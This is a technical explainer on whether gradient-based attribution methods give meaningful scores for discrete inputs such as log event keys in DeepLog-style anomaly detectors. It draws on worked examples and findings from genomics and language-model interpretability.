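# Are gradient-based attributions meaningful for log event keys and other discrete inputs?

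## What is a log event key, and how can a gradient be taken through it?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output for a particular input. They differentiate the output with respect to the input and use the derivatives to give each input feature a score, which is meant to measure how much that feature contributed. This is easiest to understand for images, where each feature is the brightness of a pixel and can change by a small amount. Many networks instead take symbols, such as words, DNA bases or the types of event in a computer's log. A symbol can only be kept, removed or replaced with another symbol. These networks first convert each symbol into a vector of numbers, and attribution methods differentiate with respect to that vector. Log anomaly detection, the automatic search for signs of failure or attack in the messages that software writes as it runs, is a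 good setting for studying the consequences because it has few symbols and each has a plain meaning.

### From a log line to an event key

A log line mixes fixed text with values that differ from run to run. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (Wijesinghe and Hemmati, 2023) gives the example "Received block 3587508140051953248 of size 67108864". A log parser replaces the two numbers with asterisks, which leaves the template "Received block * of size *". If the raw line also has a timestamp and a severity level such as INFO, those are removed first, as in a worked example in *VoBERT* (Hofman, 2023), a thesis on logs whose wording changes over time. The event key is the template's identifier. If the parser numbers this template 17, the detector works with 17, and the sequence of keys does not include the block number or the size.

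When the source code is available, a key can be defined more cleanly. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the string constant in the print statement that produced the line, so every line of the form "Took * seconds to build instance." shares one key. Parsers usually have only the lines and must infer the constants. The parser Spell looks for the longest common subsequence of two messages, while Drain sorts messages through a tree of fixed depth. Different parsers can produce different keys from the same logs. On the most common benchmark, described below, Du and colleagues worked with 29 keys, while Wijesinghe and Hemmati got 53 templates from a version of Drain. A score for "key 17" therefore applies to a category that depends on the parser, and another parser might have split it in two.

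### DeepLog and the HDFS logs

The benchmark comes from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores files in blocks spread over many machines. Jobs on more than 200 rented Amazon servers produced about 11.2 million log lines in 39 hours, and Hadoop experts labelled the abnormal ones. Each line names a block, so researchers can group all the lines about one block into a session. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) count 575,061 sessions, of which 16,838 (2.93%) are anomalous. The sessions average 19.4 events each.

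The sessions are so repetitive that 98.09% of them match another session key for key. This repetition inflates detectors' scores. A recurrent network that Xiao and colleagues trained on labelled sessions reached an average precision of 0.999 on a random split, but only 0.627 when sessions with identical event counts had to stay on the same side of the split. The repetition also means that training constrains a network's output on rather few patterns of keys, which affects how informative its derivatives can be.

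Most later work builds on the detector DeepLog or compares itself with it. DeepLog treats a log as a language and learns to predict the next key from the last few. Its network, a long short-term memory (LSTM), processes the keys one at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. With a window of three keys, the normal sequence 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 gives three training examples: 22, 5, 11 should lead to 9; 5, 11, 9 to 11; and 11, 9, 11 to 26. Training uses only normal data. On HDFS, Du and colleagues used 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1% of the total.

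At detection time the network takes the last $h$ keys and returns a probability for every key in the vocabulary. DeepLog sorts these probabilities and accepts the key that actually comes next if it is among the top $g$. Otherwise it raises an alarm, and one alarm is enough to mark the whole session as anomalous. The allowance for several candidates is necessary because normal execution branches: a system that is trying to reach a host may log either "Waiting for * to respond" or "Connected to *". The defaults are $h = 10$ and $g = 9$, so nine of the 29 HDFS keys pass at every step. With these settings Du and colleagues report 833 false alarms and 619 missed anomalies among more than 560,000 test sessions. (DeepLog has a second model for the numbers that the parser strips out. It has no bearing on keys.)

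When our line about the received block arrives, DeepLog checks key 17 against the ranking. Key 17 then enters the window and helps predict each of the next ten keys before it drops out.

Attribution applies only to the second role, a key's role as an input. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, trained a DeepLog network on the 29 HDFS keys with windows of ten and used several attribution methods to explain an alarm on the window 4, 10, 9, 13, 6, 7, 10, 13, 6, 10. Key 4 records the start of a block transfer, and key 10 the routine end of a process called a packet responder. Keys 9, 13 and 6 record exceptions, and key 7 an interruption. The key that set off the alarm was the next one, another 9. The methods score each of the ten keys in the window but not this eleventh key, because it is not an input to that prediction.

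### How a key enters the network

A network computes with numbers, and designers have used four ways to turn a key into numbers.

- A raw integer. The key's number goes in as if it were a quantity. One re-implementation of DeepLog, in EGH400-1 Documentation's *July 20th 2022* (2022), feeds the network blocks of 32 windows by ten keys by one number.
- A one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place of the key that occurs and 0 elsewhere. The original DeepLog does this, so each HDFS key becomes a vector of 29 entries.
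- A learned embedding. The network keeps a table with one vector per key and adjusts the vectors during training along with its other weights. The LSTM of Xiao and colleagues uses 32 numbers per key.
- An embedding of the template's text. The detector LogAnomaly averages vectors for the words in the template. Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, pass the whole template through a pretrained language model and get 384 numbers. Templates with similar wording then tend to get similar vectors.

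A detector's name isn't enough to tell which of these it uses. *OneLog* (2021) lists DeepLog as a one-hot model, whereas *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) describes DeepLog's input as an index assigned to each event. The difference may be small for detection, but it determines what the gradient is taken with respect to in attribution.

If the network takes event keys as raw integers, a derivative exists because the network multiplies the number by a weight and would accept 17.01 as well as 17. But that derivative measures the effect of moving from key 17 towards key 18, and the parser's numbering is arbitrary.

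In the table-based designs, the integer only picks a row, so there is no derivative with respect to it. A table of 29 rows has nothing between row 17 and row 18, so there is no small step over which to measure a change. The FAQ for Captum, a widely used attribution library, warns that gradients with respect to token indices are impossible and directs users to the output of the embedding layer. A small program in a PyTorch forum thread, *Integrated gradients with captum and handmade transformer model*, stores the index as a decimal number to try to get around this. However, the program must convert the index back to an integer before the lookup, and gradients can't pass through that conversion.

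The way round is to write the lookup as a matrix product. Let the vocabulary have $V$ keys, and let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with $V$ rows and $d$ columns, whose row $e_j$ is the vector for key $j$. If $x$ is the one-hot vector for key $k$, then

$$xE = \sum_{j=1}^{V} x_j\, e_j = e_k ,$$

because every term except the $k$-th is multiplied by zero. Take three keys with the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The one-hot vector for the second key is $(0, 1, 0)$, and the product is $(0, 2)$. Fetching the second row gives the same answer with less arithmetic.

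Now there are two places to differentiate. Let $F$ be some output of the network and let $q = \partial F / \partial e$ be its gradient at the vector that came out of the lookup. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the $j$-th one-hot entry is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = e_j \cdot q .$$

If $q = (0.5, -0.1)$ in the toy example, the one-hot gradient is $(0.5, -0.2, -0.6)$. It has an entry for every key in the vocabulary, including the two that did not occur. The calculation is sound, but it treats the one-hot entries as continuous variables. It therefore allows an input that is 99% key 2 and 1% key 3, which does not correspond to any log a computer could write.

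### Gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients

Here $v_t$ is the vector at position $t$ of the window, and $v$ is all ten vectors together. The simplest attribution is the gradient $q_t = \partial F / \partial v_t$, which measures how fast the output changes as $v_t$ moves away from its current value.

Gradient × input scores the key by the dot product of its vector and this gradient, $v_t \cdot q_t$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain that practitioners inspect a linear model by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature, and that the gradient is the natural stand-in for the coefficient when the model is not linear. For a key, the embedding and the one-hot vector give the same result. In the toy example, the embedding gives $(0,2)\cdot(0.5,-0.1) = -0.2$, and the product for the one-hot vector is the second entry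 of its gradient, also $-0.2$.

Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, which can be zero even when the input has a large effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

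Their remedy is integrated gradients (IG). It requires a baseline $v'$, an input that stands for the absence of whatever is being scored, and it adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i} = (v_{t,i} - v'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(v' + \alpha (v - v')\big)}{\partial v_{t,i}}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $i$ runs over the components of the vector at position $t$. In the example, with 0 as the baseline, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is one half, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, as it should be. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient evaluations at 20 to 300.

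IG has a property called completeness, which means that the scores over all positions and components sum to $F(v) - F(v')$. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and is the main reason for the method's appeal. But completeness fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley–Shubik method from economics on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the baseline at zero and the input at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. IG attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik attributes one half to each input. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

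The other free choice is the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes it as an uninformative reference, such as a black image, to which the model assigns a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero vector for text. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* also lists the padding token, neutral text and the average embedding, and warns that the choice substantially changes the results. The near-zero condition is also a problem for a next-key predictor, because the probabilities of the 29 keys sum to 1 on every input. No baseline makes them all small, and one that works for one key's output may work badly for another's.

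### From vector components to one score per key

The formulas give a number for each component of the vector, but an operator wants a single number for the event. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on film reviews, sums each word's attributions across all embedding dimensions. This is the usual practice, and it applies unchanged to event keys. The sum keeps the sign and, for IG, completeness. The alternative is to take a norm, the length of the vector of component scores.

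Summing a key's component scores can rank events differently from taking their Euclidean norm. Suppose one key has component scores of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and another has 0.1 three times. The second key ranks higher by sum, 0.3 to 0.2, but the first ranks higher by norm, 0.79 to 0.17, because its large components no longer cancel. A norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a key that raised the output from one that lowered it. Some authors take the norm of the gradient alone, without multiplying by the embedding, so the key's own vector only determines where the gradient is measured. The sign and size of the summed score depend on where the embedding table happens to place the key.

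### Which output to differentiate

DeepLog's actual decision is an alarm or no alarm, and it depends on a rank. A rank stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attribution has to use a smooth substitute, and there are three candidates. The network's last layer produces a number $z_j$ for each key $j$, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

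$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)} ,$$

and the training loss for an observed key $j$ is $-\log p_j$, which is large when the key is a surprise.

Probability and loss are close relatives. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla(-\log p_j) = -\nabla z_j + \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k , \qquad \nabla p_j = -\,p_j\, \nabla(-\log p_j) .$$

At any one input, the gradients of the loss and the probability point in opposite directions. A positive score therefore means that a key made the observed event more surprising if the score is for the loss, and more expected if it is for the probability. Readers can't interpret a coloured table of attributions without knowing which was used. Alarms concern keys with low probability, and if $p_j$ is one in a million, the probability gradient is a million times smaller than the loss gradient. For gradient × input, this rescales all ten scores equally and doesn't change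 their order by magnitude. IG scores need not be rescaled equally, because $p_j$ changes along the path and gives different parts of it different weight.

Logits have a deeper problem, which *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes for image classifiers. Adding any function $s(v)$ of the input to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and each term of its denominator by $\exp(s(v))$, which cancels. The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient therefore stay the same on every input, as do DeepLog's ranking and alarms. But each logit's gradient changes by $\nabla s$, which can be any vector.

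Let $s(v) = c \cdot v_1$, where $c$ is a fixed vector we choose and $v_1$ is the vector at the first position of the window, which holds key 4 in the example of Bhusal and colleagues. Gradient × input on the logit now gives key 4 an extra $c \cdot v_1$. A suitable $c$ makes this event the most or least important in the window, even though the detector behaves exactly as before. IG has the same problem, because the logit itself has changed and the scores sum to the new difference.

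Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. Their argument does not show that ordinary training produces such distortions, and they find it puzzling that logit gradients in trained image classifiers look so orderly. They propose that this happens because the logits also implicitly encode how the data are distributed. For log detectors, the safe choice is to differentiate the loss, the probability or the difference between two logits, because $s$ cancels in all three. Using a difference also makes the question more specific, such as why the network ranked an exception below "Verification succeeded".

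Choosing the output removes one source of arbitrariness but leaves another. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that loss gradients can diverge widely while the loss values do not. With 29 keys and windows of ten, the detector can only receive about 420 trillion different inputs. A derivative describes how the output behaves in an arbitrarily small region around one of them. If different keys have different vectors, a small enough region around the vector for key 17 contains no other key's vector. This leaves open whether a derivative with respect to that vector carries any information about the key.

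## Does the gradient predict what happens when one key is replaced by another?

The derivative at a key's vector can be informative even though no other key lies nearby, because it gives an estimate of the replacement effect, the change in the detector's output when one real key replaces another. A replacement can occur in a log, unlike a small change to a vector. We can also compute its effect exactly by running the detector on both sequences and subtracting the outputs, then compare the result with the estimate.

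### The first-order estimate

Hold every position of the window fixed except one, and write $F(e)$ for the output as a function of the vector $e$ at that position. If the position holds key $k$, the effect of putting key $j$ there is $F(e_j) - F(e_k)$. The gradient $q$ at $e_k$ is the slope of $F$ at that point. Extending the slope in a straight line all the way to $e_j$ gives

$$F(e_j) - F(e_k) \approx (e_j - e_k)\cdot q .$$

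Since $e_j \cdot q$ is the $j$-th entry of the one-hot gradient $G$, the estimate is also $G_j - G_k$. In the toy example with three keys, the one-hot gradient was $(0.5, -0.2, -0.6)$ and key 2 occupied the position. Replacing it with key 1 should therefore change the output by $0.5 - (-0.2) = 0.7$, and replacing it with key 3 should change it by $-0.4$. A single backward pass gives the estimates for every position and alternative key, which for a DeepLog window is $10 \times 28 = 280$ estimates.

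Gradient × input, the product $e_k \cdot q$, estimates how far the output would fall if the zero vector replaced $e_k$. Usually no key has the zero vector as its embedding, so the product doesn't estimate the effect of replacing one key with another.

The formula is in regular use, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) credits it to HotFlip, a 2018 method by Ebrahimi and colleagues that searches for the most effective token substitutions. An attacker can tolerate a rough estimate because one good substitution among many candidates is enough, but explaining a prediction requires the estimate to be right for the particular keys in the window.

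For a linear model it is exactly right. If $F(e) = b + w \cdot e$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and $F(e_j) - F(e_k) = w \cdot (e_j - e_k)$ with nothing left over. Some trained networks come close to this. In an early treatment of categorical inputs, Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, trained a network with two hidden layers to classify film reviews. Each input was 1 if a given word occurred in the review and 0 if not, and he took derivatives as if these inputs were continuous. He then averaged the gradients over the test set and used the averages as the weights of a linear classifier. It agreed with the network on 24,907 of 25,000 reviews, or 99.6%, and he concluded that the network had learned an essentially linear function. (The agreement is about which side of the boundary a review falls on, so the sizes of individual word effects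 could still be off.)

Hechtlinger's other network read word embeddings, and he ranked the words by the norm of the gradient. In the phrase "ape was outstanding", the top word was "ape". He attributed this to the network reading "ape" together with the words after it. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is at a position, but not what the word there contributes compared with some other word.

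### The curvature term

When $F$ is not linear, the estimate leaves something out. Write $\delta = e_j - e_k$ for the step from one key to the other, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at $e_k$. Taylor's theorem gives

$$F(e_j) - F(e_k) = \delta \cdot q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

The curvature term can be as large as the first-order term. Suppose the embedding has one dimension, $F(e) = e^2$, and two keys have embeddings $1$ and $-1$. The gradient at the first key is $2$ and the step to the second is $-2$, so the first-order estimate of the change in $F$ is $-4$. The curvature term is $+4$, so the replacement doesn't change $F$ at all.

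A linear approximation is ordinarily made safe by taking a smaller step, because halving $\delta$ halves the first term but quarters the second. Replacing one key with another doesn't allow a smaller step. Any two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and learned vectors lie wherever training left them, usually well apart if the network has to distinguish the keys. The error depends on how much the slope changes between the two keys, and training doesn't directly constrain the slope there. Distance alone doesn't determine the error, since one could halve every vector in the embedding table and double the next layer's weights without changing any term in the expansion.

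The gradient's prediction fails in a slightly different way for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero at a typical point. The error comes from changes in slope between the two keys, which cannot be found from the Hessian at the first key. DeepLog's LSTM uses smooth functions, so the expansion above does apply to it.

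In a recent method for training language models, the results depended on the choice of replacement. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use a reward model that scores each step of a model's reasoning. They apply the first-order formula to estimate how the score would change if an uninformative "null" token replaced each token in turn, then divide the reward among the tokens accordingly. The trained model averaged 53.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks with the padding token as the null token, 52.5% with the mean of all embeddings, 51.4% with the zero vector and 50.3% with the end-of-turn token. Giving every token in a step the same reward achieved 50.6%, slightly better than using the end-of-turn token. Wu, Tan and colleagues suggest that the mean and the zero vector do worse than padding because the reward model never encounters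 them as inputs, which may make the linear estimate less reliable. That is plausible, but benchmark scores are indirect evidence because they don't measure how close any single estimate came to the real replacement effect.

### Gradients that point away from every real key

Even a perfect linear estimate depends only on differences between entries of the one-hot gradient, but the entries themselves can be arbitrary. At any position in a real log, the one-hot entries sum to 1. The vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1 are the valid mixtures of keys and form a simplex. With three keys, the simplex is a triangle in three-dimensional space with a real key at each corner. Training data lie only at the corners, and no real input leaves the plane of the triangle.

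Suppose a model's gradient with respect to its one-hot input is $(5, 4, 6)$ at a position that holds key 1. Adding $10(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ to the model's output changes no prediction on any log, because the bracket is zero for every real key. But the gradient becomes $(15, 14, 16)$, and gradient × input for key 1 rises from 5 to 15. Subtracting the same term from the original output gives a gradient of $(-5, -6, -4)$, and the score for key 1 becomes $-5$. Models that make the same predictions on every log can therefore give key 1 a large positive score or a negative one.

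Using the loss instead of a logit removed the arbitrariness that Srinivas and Fleuret identified, but it doesn't help here, because the added term can be part of any output. The added term doesn't change the first-order replacement estimates, which in all three versions are $-1$ for going from key 1 to key 2 and $+1$ for going from key 1 to key 3.

Ordinary networks have this freedom built in. A unit in the first layer computes $\sum_j w_j x_j + b$. Adding a constant $c$ to every weight and subtracting $c$ from the bias leaves the unit's value unchanged for every real key, so the training data cannot determine $c$. Plain gradient descent never even moves the parameters in that direction, and whatever the random initialisation put there stays. (In a network with learned embeddings, the equivalent change shifts the origin of the embedding space.)

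The remedy is to subtract the mean of the gradient's entries at each position. The mean of $(5, 4, 6)$ is 5 and the mean of $(15, 14, 16)$ is 15, and both gradients become $(0, -1, 1)$. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, derived this correction geometrically for DNA, where the four bases A, C, G and T play the role of keys. The unit vector perpendicular to the simplex is $n = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1)$. The off-simplex component of the gradient is its projection on $n$, and removing it leaves

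$$G - (G \cdot n)\,n = G - \mu\,(1,1,1,1), \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j G_j .$$

For a vocabulary of $V$ keys, the same steps give the mean over $V$ entries.

In terms of embeddings, let $\bar e$ be the average of all the rows of the embedding table. The corrected score for the key that occurs is

$$G_k - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j} G_j = e_k \cdot q - \bar e \cdot q = (e_k - \bar e)\cdot q ,$$

which is gradient × input with the mean embedding subtracted first. In the toy example the mean of $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-1,1)$ is $(0,1)$, and the corrected score for key 2 is $(0,1)\cdot(0.5,-0.1) = -0.1$. Subtracting the mean of $(0.5, -0.2, -0.6)$, which is $-0.1$, from the second entry gives the same number.

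*Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) derives the same correction differently. It averages the first-order replacement estimates over all the bases that could stand at a position and reverses the sign, which gives the formula above. A corrected score thus estimates how much higher the output is with this key than it would be, on average, with a key drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. On HDFS, a rare exception therefore counts as much towards that average as the most routine event.

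### How large the off-simplex component is

The added term $10(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ is artificial, and a trained network might behave sensibly off the simplex anyway. To test this, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial DNA sequences of 200 bases each and planted known motifs, which are short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Sequences in the positive class had three to five motifs from a small core set, while those in the negative class had motifs from a much larger pool. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the classes apart, each 50 times from different random initialisations, and computed the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position.

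Most angles were near zero, which is somewhat surprising given how unconstrained the networks are off the simplex. But in a typical attribution map, 20–40% of positions had an angle above 30 degrees, 10–20% above 45 degrees and 5–15% above 60 degrees. At 45 degrees, the off-simplex component is as long as the part that carries information about real bases, and at 60 degrees it is 1.7 times as long. The invented gradient $(5, 4, 6)$ has an angle of 81 degrees. Networks trained on real protein-binding data gave similar figures. Larger random weights at initialisation made the off-simplex component larger, as expected if training leaves part of the initialisation in place.

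Majdandzic and colleagues planted the motifs themselves, so they could check whether the correction moved scores towards the positions that mattered. It consistently did, for both plain and integrated gradients, on three measures of similarity. The improvement in cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the other two. They used base probabilities minus 0.25 as the ground truth, which therefore has a mean of zero at each position and lies entirely within the plane of the simplex. Removing the off-simplex component then shortens the gradient without changing its dot product with the ground truth, so a positive cosine similarity can only rise. The other two measures compare gradient × input at motif positions with its values elsewhere, and their construction does not guarantee an improvement.

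All three measures also compare the scores with what a network should have learned, so a faithful explanation of a network that relied on something else would be rated poorly. Majdandzic and colleagues had no ground truth for their real data and used the average gradient map of 50 networks instead, which has a similar weakness.

The correction is often subtle even where the angle is large, because many large angles occur at positions with low scores. It changes the attribution map most where the entries at a position are all positive or all negative. The paper acknowledges that the correction removes only one source of noise, but recommends always applying it because it takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse. The paper also notes that actual substitution needs no such correction, because its inputs stay on the simplex.

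### Keys that never occurred at a position

Subtracting the mean treats the whole simplex as territory that the data cover. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Representable but Unlearned*, object that the data often cover much less. Suppose every training sequence has G at some position. The data then occupy a single corner of the simplex there. Take the model $f(x) = \theta x_A$, which responds only to an A at that position. It outputs zero on every training sequence whatever the value of $\theta$, so training cannot determine $\theta$. Its gradient in the order A, C, G, U is $(\theta, 0, 0, 0)$, and the corrected gradient is

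$$\theta\left(\tfrac{3}{4},\, -\tfrac{1}{4},\, -\tfrac{1}{4},\, -\tfrac{1}{4}\right).$$

The correction has removed the off-simplex component and left a number that no observation constrains.

Khodagholi and Yousefi show that this occurs in practice, in a published set of 30,483 nine-base RNA sequences from a splicing experiment. Position four is always G, so the other three bases never occur there. Position five is always C or U, so the other two never occur there. In a model that adds up a separate effect for each base at each position, five coefficients therefore cannot be estimated from the data.

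The objection applies to log detectors such as DeepLog, which trains only on normal sessions. If an exception key never occurs in those sessions, its one-hot entry is always zero, so the weights attached to it receive no gradient from the data and keep their random starting values, apart from any weight decay. The estimated effect of replacing a routine event with that exception is then a dot product with a random vector.

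A key can also appear in the training data but never at a particular position. An LSTM uses the same input weights at every step, so one occurrence at any position is enough to train the weights for that key. But a key that occurs only at the start of a session appears just in the first position of the first window, so the network is never trained with that key in position eight.

The gradient may be faithful to the model in both cases. If someone put an A where every training sequence had a G, the output of $\theta x_A$ would change by $\theta$, exactly as the gradient predicts. Khodagholi and Yousefi therefore distinguish an explanation that describes the fixed model from a dependence that training supports. If an operator reads that an exception "would have raised the alarm score by 3", the statement may be true of the detector even though no log supports it.

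The untrained entries also affect the scores of keys that did occur. In the example above, the corrected score of the G is $-\theta/4$ only because the mean includes $\theta$. Averaging only over the keys that occurred at that position in the training data would avoid this. The constant that the correction is meant to remove still cancels, because it is the same for every key, and G's score becomes zero, which is reasonable for a base that never varied.

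### Estimates against real substitutions

Genomics has the most direct evidence on how accurate the first-order estimate is for trained networks. Biologists already calculate the exact effect of each replacement using *in silico* saturation mutagenesis, in which they replace each base of a sequence with each of the other three and record the change in the network's output.

Sasse and colleagues compared the actual effects of substitutions with the estimate $G_j - G_k$ for a convolutional network that reads 251 bases and predicts how accessible that stretch of DNA is in 81 types of cell. On 9,158 sequences from a chromosome held out of training, the correlation between estimated and actual effects averaged 0.70 and was at least 0.6 for 87% of the profiles. The raw gradient did consistently worse than the differences, as expected from the off-simplex argument. However, the estimates for one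 sequence contained apparent motifs that real substitutions did not confirm, and correlations were lower where the network predicted little accessibility. Correlation also ignores scale, so the estimates could all be too large by a factor of two and the average would still be 0.70.

The agreement varied with the network's training and architecture. It peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the training data, then fell to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted best. A version with ReLUs throughout predicted as well as the others but had the lowest agreement, 0.61. A version trained with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights during training, reached 0.82 but predicted less well. Sasse and colleagues suspect that networks learn the linear effects first and later improve by learning non-linear effects, which the estimate misses.

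They defend the correlation of 0.70 by pointing out that the actual substitution effects in two networks trained from different initialisations correlated at only 0.58. That is a fair defence if the aim is to learn about biology, because the approximation adds less error than the choice of network. But this defence doesn't help someone who wants to know why one particular detector raised an alarm.

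Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, found a sharper version of the same trade-off. They trained networks to distinguish RNA that codes for proteins from RNA that does not. A network that also had to produce the beginning of the protein classified better than one trained only to classify, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911. Gradient-based estimates agreed acceptably with real mutations for the weaker classifier but poorly for the better one. They tried several estimates, including some based on integrated gradients, and the best for the better network agreed much less closely than the worst for the weaker one.

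Gradient estimates matched average effects much better than individual ones. When Valencia and Hendrix averaged effects by region over many transcripts, estimates that followed a path of gradients correlated with real mutations at 0.83 for coding RNA and 0.97 for non-coding RNA, even in the better network. Gradient estimates may therefore be good enough to find out which events a log detector generally responds to, but still be unreliable for a single alarm. Valencia and Hendrix advise checking them against direct substitution before using them.

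Researchers have tested the same formula on activations inside language models. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in, say, one name, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change as $\delta \cdot q$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations. This evidence is indirect because the change is made inside the network rather than at the embedding.

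The gradient's predictions have been accurate in some networks and poor in others. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports correlations for two models that control robots: 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Evidently, we can't infer from good agreement in one network that the estimates will be accurate in another, even when both do the same kind of job.

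In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tried to correct the estimate by adding the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. They also tried splitting the step into five shorter ones and recomputing the gradient and curvature term for each. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects.

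| Model and task | First-order estimate | With curvature term | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | not run |
| GPT-2, swapped names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, swapped names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

Adding the curvature term removes nearly all of the error for Gemma-2-2B but only about a third for GPT-2, where taking five steps removes more than four fifths. With swapped names in Pythia-410M, the step is so long that adding the curvature term overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, where one token is replaced with a random one, the estimate is off by half the range or more and no correction helps much. Zhang and Wang trace the dominant error to the layers after the patched component. A change to an event key passes through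 every layer of the detector, so the non-linearity of all those layers affects the estimate.

They also propose a warning sign, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Its ratio of 1.32 was high enough to flag the estimate as unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The ratio would work for keys too, with $\delta = e_j - e_k$, but calculating it for one replacement takes more computation than running the detector on the replaced sequence.

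Errors can be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, which is why a few exact measurements can improve the remaining estimates. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with the linear estimate within about 10% of the real change in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. But that figure is a median over eight chains of reasoning, and the intervention shrank a token's internal vector towards zero instead of replacing it with another token's vector. The curvature in the direction of another token can be quite different.

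None of these experiments used event keys, and log detectors are probably a hard case for the gradient, because one key is a tenth of a DeepLog window and may decide which branch of the program the detector expects next, whereas one base is a small part of a 251-base sequence. There is also less need to approximate, because a DeepLog window has only 280 single-key replacements to run. Sasse and colleagues measured speed-ups from 25-fold on 251-base sequences to 8,000-fold on 20,000-base sequences.

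## How does the choice of embedding change an attribution's sign and size?

The estimated effect of replacing one key with another uses the difference between their vectors. Gradient × input uses only the vector of the key that occurred, so its value depends on that vector's position relative to the origin of the embedding space. The origin can be moved without changing any prediction, so its position can't be determined from log data.

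### Two detectors with identical outputs

For example, a detector might read one event and compute an alarm score $F(e) = w \cdot e + b$, with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. It has two keys, OPEN with the embedding $(1, 2)$ and ERROR with the embedding $(3, 1)$.

We can build a second detector by shifting both embeddings by $(-3, 0)$, which moves OPEN to $(-2, 2)$ and ERROR to $(0, 1)$. The product $w \cdot e$ falls by 3 for each key, and setting $b = 3$ offsets this decrease.

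| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Output for OPEN | 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 | −2 − 2 + 3 = −1 |
| Output for ERROR | 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 | 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient × input for ERROR | +2 | −1 |
| Gradient × (ERROR − OPEN) | +3 | +3 |

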